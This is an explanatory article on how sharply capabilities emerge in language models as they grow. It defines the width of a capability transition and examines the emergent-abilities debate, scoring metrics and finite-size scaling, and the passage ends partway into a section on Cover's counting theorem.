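# How sharply AI capabilities appear as models grow: the width of the transition from failure to success

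## What is the width of a capability transition?

A capability transition is the range of model sizes over which AI systems go from failing at a task to succeeding at it, and its width is the length of that range. Small models do no better than guessing, large ones get nearly everything right, and between them the score often rises along an S-shaped curve. Some writers hold that the transition gets narrower as models get larger, usually by analogy with phase transitions in physics, such as water freezing at a definite temperature. Testing this against data requires a definition of width, and the choice of definition matters because "sharper with size" has at least three meanings, and one can be true when another is not.

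Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A network's size is usually measured by its parameter count, N, which is the number of adjustable weights it has. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking them, and accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, performance on most of these tasks improved smoothly with model size, while on others it stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. The 2022 paper *Emergent abilities of large language models* called such jumps emergent and likened them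 to phase transitions.

An S-curve of benchmark scores need not run from 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so a model that scores at this chance level has shown no ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores can level off below 100% because the benchmark contains errors.

The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as long as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. Each factor of ten is called a decade. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, by Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, defends this convention on the practical ground that developers scale models by multiplying their size. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, roughly a factor of eight each time, and its LaMDA models went up by factors of two.

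### The logistic curve

Write x for log₁₀ N. The standard description of the S is the logistic curve, here with chance level c and ceiling A:

$$S(x) = c + \frac{A - c}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

The threshold is x₀, where the exponential equals 1, the fraction equals half of A − c, and the score is halfway between chance and ceiling. The slope per decade is k, so a larger k gives a steeper curve.

To get the width, first strip off the floor and the ceiling. Let f = (S − c)/(A − c) be the share of the rise that the model has completed. The formula then rearranges to

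$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = k\,(x - x_0)$$

At f = 0.9 the left side equals ln 9, and at f = 0.1 it equals −ln 9. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the two points:

$$w = \frac{2\ln 9}{k} \approx \frac{4.4}{k} \text{ decades}$$

A slope of 4.4 per decade means a width of one decade, and a slope of 2.2 means a width of two. The width does not depend on the chance level, the ceiling or the threshold, so a transition at a million parameters can have the same width as one at a trillion, though whether it does has to be measured.

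Some papers write the same curve with a power in place of the exponential. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model pass rates as a floor plus a gain multiplied by 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for one fixed model, C_mid is the midpoint and B is an exponent. B equals k divided by ln 10, so the width is 2 log₁₀ 9 / B, or about 1.9/B decades. A width from their fits therefore measures how much longer that model must train to cross the transition, not how much larger it must be.

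Suppose a test has four-option questions, 5% of which have the wrong answer marked as correct, so the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 95%. Suppose also that the threshold is 10 billion parameters and the slope is 4 per decade.

| Parameters | Share of the rise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 10% | 32% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 60% |
| 35 billion | 90% | 88% |
| 100 billion | 98.2% | 93.7% |

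The transition is 4.39/4, or 1.10, decades wide, which is a factor of about 12.5 in model size. This width can't be measured from the sizes at which the raw score reaches 10% and 90%, because the raw score includes correct guesses. No model scores below 25%, so there would be no lower end, and the upper end would be 44 billion parameters instead of 35 billion.

The logistic curve is used mostly because it fits tolerably well. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, drew on about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent phenomena follow a smooth sigmoid. Other S-shaped curves can also fit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, which gives a lopsided S. That paper corrects for chance in the way described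 above, with the ceiling at 100%, but it measures the floor instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 10%-to-90% definition applies to any S-shaped curve, but the 4.4/k shortcut applies only to the logistic.

The definition requires both ends of the curve, but often only one is observed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, the plateau typically appears far beyond the compute that most training runs can reach. Over the range that the runs cover, an S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit, with R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.99 on average. A straight line has no ceiling, so it has no 90% point from which to calculate a width.

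### Changing the horizontal axis

If the hypothetical transition moves to a threshold of 1 trillion parameters with the same slope, its width is still 1.10 decades, but it now runs from 282 billion to 3.5 trillion parameters. Its absolute range grows a hundredfold, from 33 billion parameters to 3.3 trillion. Had that range stayed at 33 billion, the width would have shrunk to 0.014 decades. Whether a transition has widened therefore depends on whether its width is measured in decades or in parameters.

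Wei discusses the objection that emergence plots look abrupt only because their axes are logarithmic. Wei redrew one of the plots with a linear axis and found the same spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This is expected, because the two sizes are only 0.27 decades apart, and a rise that narrow looks steep on either axis. The objection is stronger for wide transitions. If a logistic curve in log N is at least 1.9 decades wide, its S shape comes from the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same curve has no flat beginning and is steepest at zero parameters, then gradually flattens.

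Wei also concedes that with enough intermediate sizes the improvement would probably be smooth. Nobody expects a network with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%. Sharpness is therefore a matter of degree, and the width of the transition measures it. Wei still thinks, reasonably, that a flat stretch followed by a rise is notable, because performance on the flat stretch can't be used to predict what comes next.

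Widths measured in parameters must be converted for plots with training compute on the horizontal axis. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training data, so if data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as N². Then log C = 2 log N plus a constant, and every distance on the log axis doubles. For example, the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes GPT-2 as a version of the original GPT with about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, an increase of about one decade in parameters and two in compute. The invented transition, 1.10 decades wide in parameters, becomes 2.20 decades wide in compute, and its slope drops from 4 to 2.

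The factor of two holds only if training data grows in proportion to N. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, compute is proportional to N and the two widths are equal. More generally, if data grows as N to the power a, the factor is 1 + a. If a plot mixes models from different developers, each with its own ratio of data to parameters, no single factor converts one width to the other.

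Some axes have no natural unit. Ho and colleagues place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that each score is a logistic function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, times a slope specific to that benchmark. The width of a benchmark on this scale is 4.4 divided by its slope, in capability units. But doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would fit the data just as well, so they fix the unit by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1. A width on this scale can be compared with WinoGrande's, but converting it to a number of parameters requires a further assumption about how capability grows with model size.

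### Changing the score

The apparent width of the transition depends just as much on what the vertical axis measures. *Emergent abilities and grokking* illustrates this with an athlete in training who jumps a little higher each month, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero and then shoots up.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a version with equations. Suppose an answer takes T tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), every token has to be right, and the tokens are independent. Suppose also that the model's loss per token, its average prediction error above the level that no amount of training can remove, falls as a power law in compute. Then

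$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-aTC^{-\alpha}}$$

with constants a and α. They describe this as a very gradual sigmoid in C and a more abrupt one in log C. Now report the same results as log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. This score counts the nines of reliability: 90%, 99%, 99.9%. Once errors are rare, it is close to a straight line in log C. No model has changed a single answer.

Solving their formula for 10% and 90% accuracy gives a width of 1.34/α decades of compute. This doesn't depend on T, so longer answers move the threshold to the right without changing the width. In the coin example in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the score is the probability that several coins all land heads, and the horizontal axis is the probability that a single coin does. The score climbs from 10% to 90% as that probability goes from 0.10 to 0.90 with one coin, but from 0.79 to 0.99 with ten. So requiring more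 correct steps sharpens the transition when the axis is success per step, but doesn't change its width when the axis is log compute and the loss follows a power law. Both are toy models, and real errors are not independent, but the claim that long tasks have sharper transitions can't be assessed without knowing the axis.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, traces apparent jumps in ability to the choice of score. In a thread of the same name on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter observed that you can always re-express a smooth S-curve so that it looks linear. Another argued that you can just as easily bend a straight line and call it emergent, which would make claims about emergence trivial. Both are mathematically right, because for any strictly rising curve, one rescaling of the score makes it straight and another makes it as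 close to a step as you like.

A third commenter objected that anyone can find a flattering rescaling in hindsight, whereas accuracy was the natural choice before the results came in. The reply was that partial credit for nearly correct answers is also natural. Wei prefers accuracy for tasks like 15 + 23, where only 38 is useful and any partial credit would be arbitrary. That seems right for arithmetic but is less obvious for tasks like writing an essay.

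Rescaling the score changes which levels of performance count as 10% and 90% of the way up, but it does not change the models' sizes or how many questions they get right. In the invented example, the 2.8-billion-parameter model gets 32% of the questions right and the 35-billion-parameter model gets 88%, and their sizes differ by a factor of 12.5 however the score is scaled. A width is therefore meaningful once its axis and score are stated, preferably before anyone looks at the curve, and two widths are comparable when they share both. The default here is decades of parameters and accuracy corrected for chance.

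The width of a transition is a property of models on a particular test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns that a small increase in benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that test makers decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. The curve is steeper when questions cluster around a similar difficulty than when their difficulty varies widely.

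### Three readings of "sharper with size"

Under reading A, tasks with larger thresholds have narrower transitions, where threshold and width are both measured along log N. If a task with a threshold of 10 billion parameters has a width of 1.1 decades, a task with a threshold of 1 trillion should have a width of, say, 0.5 decades. If the slope k is the same for every task, reading A is false. This is the reading that matters to someone who wants to know whether, as models grow, the next ability will arrive with less warning than the last.

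Reading B compares models. Hold the size fixed, vary something else (noise in the input, the amount of data, the length of the task), and measure the width of the transition in that other control variable. Then do it again with a larger model. The claim is that the larger model has the narrower transition. Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, supply a clear case. They add noise to images until a classifier can no longer recognise them, and they expect a steeper fall for larger networks. Their expectation comes from finite-size scaling, the rule in statistical physics by which a transition narrows as a system gains parts. In its simplest form, accuracy depends on noise s and size N only through the combination

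$$z = (s_c - s)\,N^{1/\nu}$$

where s_c is the critical noise level and ν a constant. A given range of z then corresponds to a range of noise that shrinks as N to the power −1/ν. With ν = 2, a network a hundred times larger has a transition ten times narrower.

Reading B does not imply reading A, as the same formula shows. If the noise is fixed somewhere below s_c and the size varies, as reading A requires, accuracy climbs with N and passes 10% and 90% of that climb at two fixed values of z, z₁ and z₂. The corresponding sizes differ by a factor of (z₂/z₁)^ν, which does not depend on the noise level. Noisier images need a larger network, but the width of the transition in decades of N is the same for all of them. Reading B holds exactly here and reading A fails, so evidence for B, however good, needs some further argument before it bears on A.

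Reading C covers cases where a curve looks steeper or more gradual only because of the chosen axis, while its width in decades of N, or in the control variable of reading B, is unchanged. For example, two tasks that both have widths of 1.10 decades, with thresholds at 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters, look equally steep on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the second looks a hundred times more gradual. Plotting both curves on the same axis with the same score and measuring again shows whether a difference belongs under C. If one plot shows a width of 2.2 decades of compute and another shows 1.1 decades of parameters, and data grew in proportion to size in both, the two widths are equivalent.

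## Were the first reported jumps produced by the scoring?

The curves that started the debate have few points. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and set the models arithmetic problems after a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a significant jump from the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, to the largest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the scores for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%.

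Ganguli and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a family of language models from DeepMind. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

Later in 2022, *Emergent abilities of large language models* grouped these results with others and described a shared pattern in which performance stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. The paper plots eight examples from five model families. One is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, another DeepMind family, did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, and the first model to beat chance was PaLM with 540 billion parameters.

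| Family | Number of sizes | Example | Models on either side of the jump | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | Three-digit addition | 13 and 175 billion | 1.13 decades |
| Gopher | 4 | MMLU | 7.1 and 280 billion | 1.60 decades |
| Chinchilla | 4 | MMLU | 7.1 and 70 billion | 0.99 decades |
| PaLM | 3 | Word in Context | 62 and 540 billion | 0.94 decades |
| LaMDA | 13 | BIG-bench arithmetic | 29 and 69 billion | 0.38 decades |

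In every row but LaMDA's, the jump falls in the widest gap between neighbouring models of that family. That is reason for suspicion, because a steady climb also looks like a jump if nobody trained the models in between. The data for three-digit addition show only that accuracy rose from 8% to 80% within 1.13 decades, not how it rose. The Gopher data show less, because the largest model may not have reached the midpoint of the rise. If the ceiling on MMLU is 100%, its score of 60% is only (60 − 25)/75, or 47%, of the rise.

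Wei and colleagues also list the scale at which each ability emerged. For three-digit addition and subtraction they give 13 billion parameters, the size at which GPT-3 got 8% of the additions right. The listed scale is therefore the size of the first tested model that clearly beats guessing, near the bottom of the S-curve. The threshold, halfway up the curve, is at a larger scale. Both depend on the model family as well as the task. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed close to it. Better training data may be one reason.

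### BIG-bench's measure of a breakthrough

The compilers of BIG-bench wanted a number for this behaviour and called it breakthroughness. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recount that figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic all ranked high on it. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be a task's scores, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Then

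$$B = \pm\,\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does. The numerator is the total change and the denominator is a typical step between neighbouring models. A curve that climbs in equal steps gets a low B. A curve that is flat nearly everywhere and then leaps gets a high one. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so B is 8.5.

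B depends heavily on which models are tested, so it does not measure width. The invented logistic transition from the previous section is 1.10 decades wide, with its threshold at 10 billion parameters. If the chance level is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, testing four models, at 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, gives a B of 2.0. Adding two models at 1 million and 10 million parameters, which get almost everything wrong, raises B to 56, though the curve is the same. B rises because the extra models add steps of almost zero, which lower the median.

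Wei and colleagues instead classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye as emergent, smoothly increasing, flat or something else. Two of them had to agree before a task counted as emergent. Of the 67 tasks they listed as emergent, 25 involved abilities that first appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 involved abilities that first appeared with PaLM. PaLM had three model sizes, so most of the 67 abilities first appeared in a family with three sizes. They admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. The chemical-element task, for example, ranks high on breakthroughness, but they list it as smoothly increasing.

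### The reply: all-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, offers a simpler explanation. A model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly with size, but the researcher gives credit only if every token is right, so early progress barely shows in the score, as in the coin example of the previous section. If errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of tokens right gets about 8% of five-token answers right. At 90% per token it gets 59%, and at 98% it gets 90%.

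Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because the answer is a single choice. Credit for a question goes from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. The model can improve steadily on that question for a long time before this happens.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test questions, because a 100-question test is too small to measure an accuracy of one in a thousand. On the larger tests, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly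 geometrically as the answers got longer, as it should if each extra token multiplies the chance of success by about the same factor.

OpenAI offered only four sizes of these models at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The gap between the two largest is 1.4 decades, wider than the corresponding gap in the original GPT-3 curve. Four points can look smooth under one score and abrupt under another, but neither curve shows what happens between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

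The second test covered BIG-bench as a whole. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics produced a high breakthrough score, and by the hand-made labels, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them anyway. The researchers had LaMDA's outputs, so they could rescore them directly. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

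"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used scoring to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size. When only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off counted, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Another family of networks classified handwritten characters a little better with each increase in size, but seemed to improve suddenly when credit required getting several characters in a row right.

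Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a few results would look emergent by chance, given the number of combinations tested. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the total at roughly a million combinations. Those figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for a few to look emergent by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" made a weaker claim in its published version than in its preprint. The preprint concluded that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version says the choice is possibly responsible for some of them, and that language models may still have abilities that emerge. Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, put it more strongly to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of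 the programmers' choice of metric".

### How much the scoring explains

Berti and colleagues are not convinced that the scoring produced the jumps. They object that edit distance rewards answers that resemble the correct one over answers that are numerically close to it. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, for example, the answer 2724 is only one token away from correct but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth-looking plots has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little room. Both criticisms seem fair. Berti and colleagues also think it is too strict to require a breakthrough score of 100, a cut-off they attribute to Schaeffer and colleagues, and suggest that scores of 20 and up might qualify. But the four-model example they use as an illustration scores 8.5, which is below 20 too.

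Wei and colleagues rescored three generative tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. The scoring could still be the cause, because Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both metrics and found that they fall sharply as the error per token goes from 5% to 10%.

The best evidence in the 2022 paper concerns cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Wei and colleagues computed it for six emergent tasks in LaMDA, the family with 13 sizes. On all six, the loss improved across the small models while accuracy stayed flat, as the scoring argument predicts. But on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where accuracy rose sharply, and scoring can't produce this "elbow" in the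 loss itself.

The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and on these the smooth improvement in loss is weak evidence of smooth progress on the task. Among the smaller models, loss fell with size on the wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, which can lower a model's loss without making it any better at telling right options from wrong ones. Accuracy rose at the model size where the two losses separated.

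*Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that many real tasks require every step to be right. For those tasks, a score that gives no partial credit may be the one that matters. The paper also argues that people often don't know how to break a task into predictable components until someone has solved it. If so, a smooth curve for the components exists in principle, but people can't use it to predict success beforehand.

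### What the reply implies for width

Most of this argument is about whether a jump is real or predictable. The same model also makes a claim about width. It is the formula of Fogelson and colleagues from the previous section, with model size in place of compute. For a task with L independent steps, and an error rate per step of about cN^−α once errors are rare, where c and α are positive constants, the chance of success is

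$$P = e^{-L\,c\,N^{-\alpha}}$$

Taking logarithms gives LcN^−α = −ln P. The right side is 2.303 at 10% success and 0.105 at 90%. Write N₁₀ and N₉₀ for the corresponding sizes and divide one equation by the other. L and c cancel:

$$\left(\frac{N_{90}}{N_{10}}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{2.303}{0.105} \approx 21.9$$

The two sizes differ by a factor of 21.9^(1/α), which gives the width of 1.34/α decades. The threshold comes from setting P to one half:

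$$N_{50} = \left(\frac{L\,c}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If L grows by a factor m, the threshold moves right by (log₁₀ m)/α decades.

| α | Width | N₉₀ / N₁₀ | Shift in threshold for ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 decades | 22 | 1 decade |
| 0.5 | 2.7 decades | 480 | 2 decades |
| 0.34 | 3.9 decades | 8,700 | 2.9 decades |

Reading A is therefore false under this model. Tasks with more steps, or with harder steps (a larger c), have larger thresholds but the same width in decades.

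Longer tasks can still look sharper on a plot, because a plot covers a limited range of sizes. With α = 1, a one-step task with a threshold of 1 billion parameters scores 50%, 93% and 99% at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, which looks gradual. A 30-step task with a threshold of 30 billion scores 0%, 12.5% and 81% at the same sizes, which looks like a sudden jump. Both transitions are 1.34 decades wide, but the plot shows the upper half of the first and the lower part of the second.

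The curve is lopsided, which makes the rise look more sudden. With α = 1, success goes from 1% to 10% when model size doubles, from 10% to 50% when it grows by another factor of 3.3, and from 50% to 90% when it grows by a further factor of 6.6.

The table should be used with an exponent fitted to the task in question. Values like 0.34 come from fits to a model's average loss over all kinds of text, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. Errors on a single task can fall much faster or slower than that average. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 scored 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Starting from the 8% score, the formula with α = 0.34 predicts only 35% at 175 billion. Matching both scores requires α = 0.94, which puts the threshold at about 51 billion parameters and the width at 1.4 decades.

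A formula with two adjustable constants can fit any two points, so the fit proves little by itself. But it also predicts 0.9% accuracy for the model with 6.7 billion parameters, and Berti and colleagues cite 1% for a model with about 6 billion. For the 2.7-billion model it predicts about one correct sum in 66,000, which would show up as zero on any ordinary test. The formula therefore describes this famous jump quite well, including the flat stretch, with an exponent nearly three times the one for average loss. All-or-nothing scoring explains the S shape, but not why arithmetic errors fell so fast with size. The exponent measures how fast they fell, and it sets the width of the transition.

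GPT-3's other addition scores show where the model is too simple. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the 175-billion-parameter version got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. If each digit were a step with the same error rate, 80.4% on three digits would imply about 75% on four and 70% on five. The actual scores fall much faster, so the steps must get harder as the numbers get longer. In the formula, this means c grows with L. If α stays at 0.94, the threshold for four-digit addition is then 0.85 decades to the right of the threshold for three-digit addition, instead of the 0.13 expected with a constant c. The width of each transition is still 1.34/α.

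### Assumptions that would restore reading A

The result depends on the power law. For any other relation between error and size, the width is the distance over which the error per step falls by a factor of 21.9, so transitions get narrower at larger thresholds if the error falls increasingly steeply on logarithmic axes. An exponential decline would have this effect, though nobody has found average loss to decline exponentially. If the error were proportional to exp(−N/N₀), with N₀ equal to 1 billion parameters, every transition would span 3.1 billion parameters. That is a width of 0.13 decades for a task with a threshold of 10 billion parameters and 0.013 decades for one with a threshold of 100 billion.

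A milder possibility is that the power law bends. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Caballero and colleagues, who explain emergence by a break between two power laws with different exponents, and acknowledge that each explanation could be true of different abilities. The elbow that Wei and colleagues saw in LaMDA's loss would fit such a break. If the exponent doubles beyond some size, transitions entirely beyond that size are half as wide. But a single break narrows transitions only once, and their width then stays constant unless further breaks keep steepening the curve.

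Reading A could also hold if α is larger for harder tasks. The scoring argument doesn't rule this out, because α is an input to it. Reading A might also hold because larger models catch their own mistakes. If a mistake remains only when both a step and an equally fallible check of that step fail, the error rate is squared, so α doubles and the width halves. An ability to check that appeared only in large models would therefore narrow the transitions with large thresholds.

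If mistakes cluster instead of occurring independently, a task behaves as if it had fewer steps. This shifts the threshold but does not change the width, as long as the clustering is the same at every model size. An error rate e that remains at every model size multiplies every success rate by exp(−Le), so longer tasks have a lower ceiling. Once the curve is rescaled to that ceiling, the width is again 1.34/α.

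### Does the S-shape survive other ways of generating text?

The formula uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct token, which is the model's chance of success if it samples from its own probabilities. Developers often use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its top-ranked token, or top-k sampling, where it samples from the k top-ranked tokens. A correct token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third, and greedy decoding outputs it only if it ranks first. A loss that changes smoothly therefore doesn't guarantee that the success rate per token does too.

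Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* by measuring how often the correct next token ranks among a model's top k. They tested 24 models from four families, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, on four datasets. The negative logarithm of that frequency falls as a power of model size, N. The fits are close (R² of at least 0.97) for k from 1 to 100, but they break down when k approaches the size of the vocabulary. A run of L tokens that must all rank in the top k then succeeds with probability exp(−LCN^−α), where C is a constant and α is the fitted exponent, which gives the same S-shaped curve as before.

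This makes the scoring argument more general, but with a limitation when k is above 1. Having the correct token among the top 100 candidates is a weak kind of success, because it means only that the model could have produced that token.

Yue and colleagues write that a longer sequence "sharpens the transition". If sharpness means the inverse of width in decades, their formula contradicts this, because it is the exponential above in different notation, and the sequence length L cancels out of the width. A longer sequence does make overall success depend more sharply on success per token, as in the coin example.

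Their exponent for k = 1 is below 0.1, which implies a transition more than 13 decades wide. For k = 100 it is near 0.2, which implies 6.7 decades. A transition 13 decades wide would stretch from one parameter to ten trillion, so no one would call it a jump. The exponents are presumably low because they come from ordinary text, where many next words are acceptable and even a perfect model often ranks a word other than the actual one first. Arithmetic has one right answer, and the exponent for three-digit addition is 0.94. This contrast confirms that a smooth power law per token is compatible with nearly any width, and that average text is the wrong place to get the exponent for a particular skill.

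### Jumps in the probability of a single token

The discussion so far has assumed that progress on each token is smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the dispute this way, giving token-level probability as an example of an underlying measure that follows a smooth power law. But Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined that probability directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* and found that it jumped.

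They used Pythia, a set of public language models with saved copies from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs that differed only in their random starting point, or seed. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers and then began to repeat it, and the model had to supply the next number. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for most of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

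All-or-nothing scoring cannot be responsible here. There is one token, so no chain of steps multiplies the errors, and probability is a continuous score.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the place to copy from. Inserting the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model from just before it recovered most of the missing performance. In a small artificial task where the researchers knew the correct pattern, nudging the heads towards it made the model learn smoothly and almost at once.

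This result weakens the assumption that progress on each token is smooth, at least for individual prompts. The plots have training time on the horizontal axis, so they don't show that transitions are narrow as model size increases. Loss averaged over millions of different tokens can also fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops suddenly, because the drops happen at different times.

The change across model sizes is more gradual. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while at smaller sizes some seeds succeeded and others never did. When the length of training is fixed, the share of runs that have made the jump by the end changes with model size. How quickly that share rises depends on how much the timing of the jump varies between seeds.

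## Why would transitions be sharper in larger networks?

The usual reason to expect sharper transitions in larger models comes from statistical physics. A system with many parts is more predictable than any one of its parts, and the more parts it has, the more abruptly it can switch from one kind of behaviour to another. All-or-nothing scoring gives no reason to expect larger models to have sharper transitions.

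### Majority voting

Suppose an odd number n of voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The share of correct votes averages p, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n) when p is near one half. For large n, this gives

$$\text{chance that the majority is right} \approx \Phi\big(2\sqrt{n}\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

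where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Φ equals 10% at z = −1.28 and 90% at z = 1.28, so the transition has a width of 1.28/√n, measured in p. With 101 voters, p has to rise from 43.6% to 56.4% for the group to go from usually wrong to usually right. With 10,001 voters, it has to rise only from 49.4% to 50.6%.

Reading B therefore holds. To test reading A, we hold p fixed and add voters. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the group's accuracy starts near the chance level of 50% and climbs towards 100%. It completes 10% of that climb with about 40 voters and 90% with about 6,800. If each voter is right 50.1% of the time, it takes about 4,000 and 680,000 voters. In both cases the second number is about 170 times the first, a width of 2.2 decades. Reading A fails because weaker voters raise the threshold without changing this width.

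The narrowing also depends on the majority rule. If the score were the share of voters who are right, it would average p for a group of any size. The score would vary less in a larger group, but the plot of average score against p would still be a straight line.

### The general rule

A phase transition is a sudden step only in a system with infinitely many parts. In a finite system the step spreads over a range, and finite-size scaling describes how that range depends on size. The earlier formula for noisy images is one example. If r is the control variable and r_c is the value at which the infinite system would switch, the curves for all sizes N coincide near r_c when plotted against (r − r_c)N^(1/ν). The finite-size scaling exponent ν sets how fast the transition narrows as N grows. If the system grows a hundredfold, the width shrinks by a factor of 100 when ν = 1 but by only 1.6 when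 ν = 10. Majority voting has ν = 2. The claim that larger networks have sharper transitions is therefore not very informative without an estimate of ν.

In ordinary matter, physicists justify the rule by the distance over which parts influence each other, which grows without limit at the critical point. An abstract neural network has no distances, but Kirkpatrick and Selman had already found the same scaling in other problems without them, such as whether a random set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Nadler and Fink cite this finding in *Finite size scaling in neural networks* and show the same scaling in simple neural networks, starting with one for which the exact answer was known.

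### Cover's counting theorem

That network is the single-layer perceptron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is positive. Each of P random examples is labeled yes or no by a coin toss, and the question is whether any setting of the N weights gets all P labels right.

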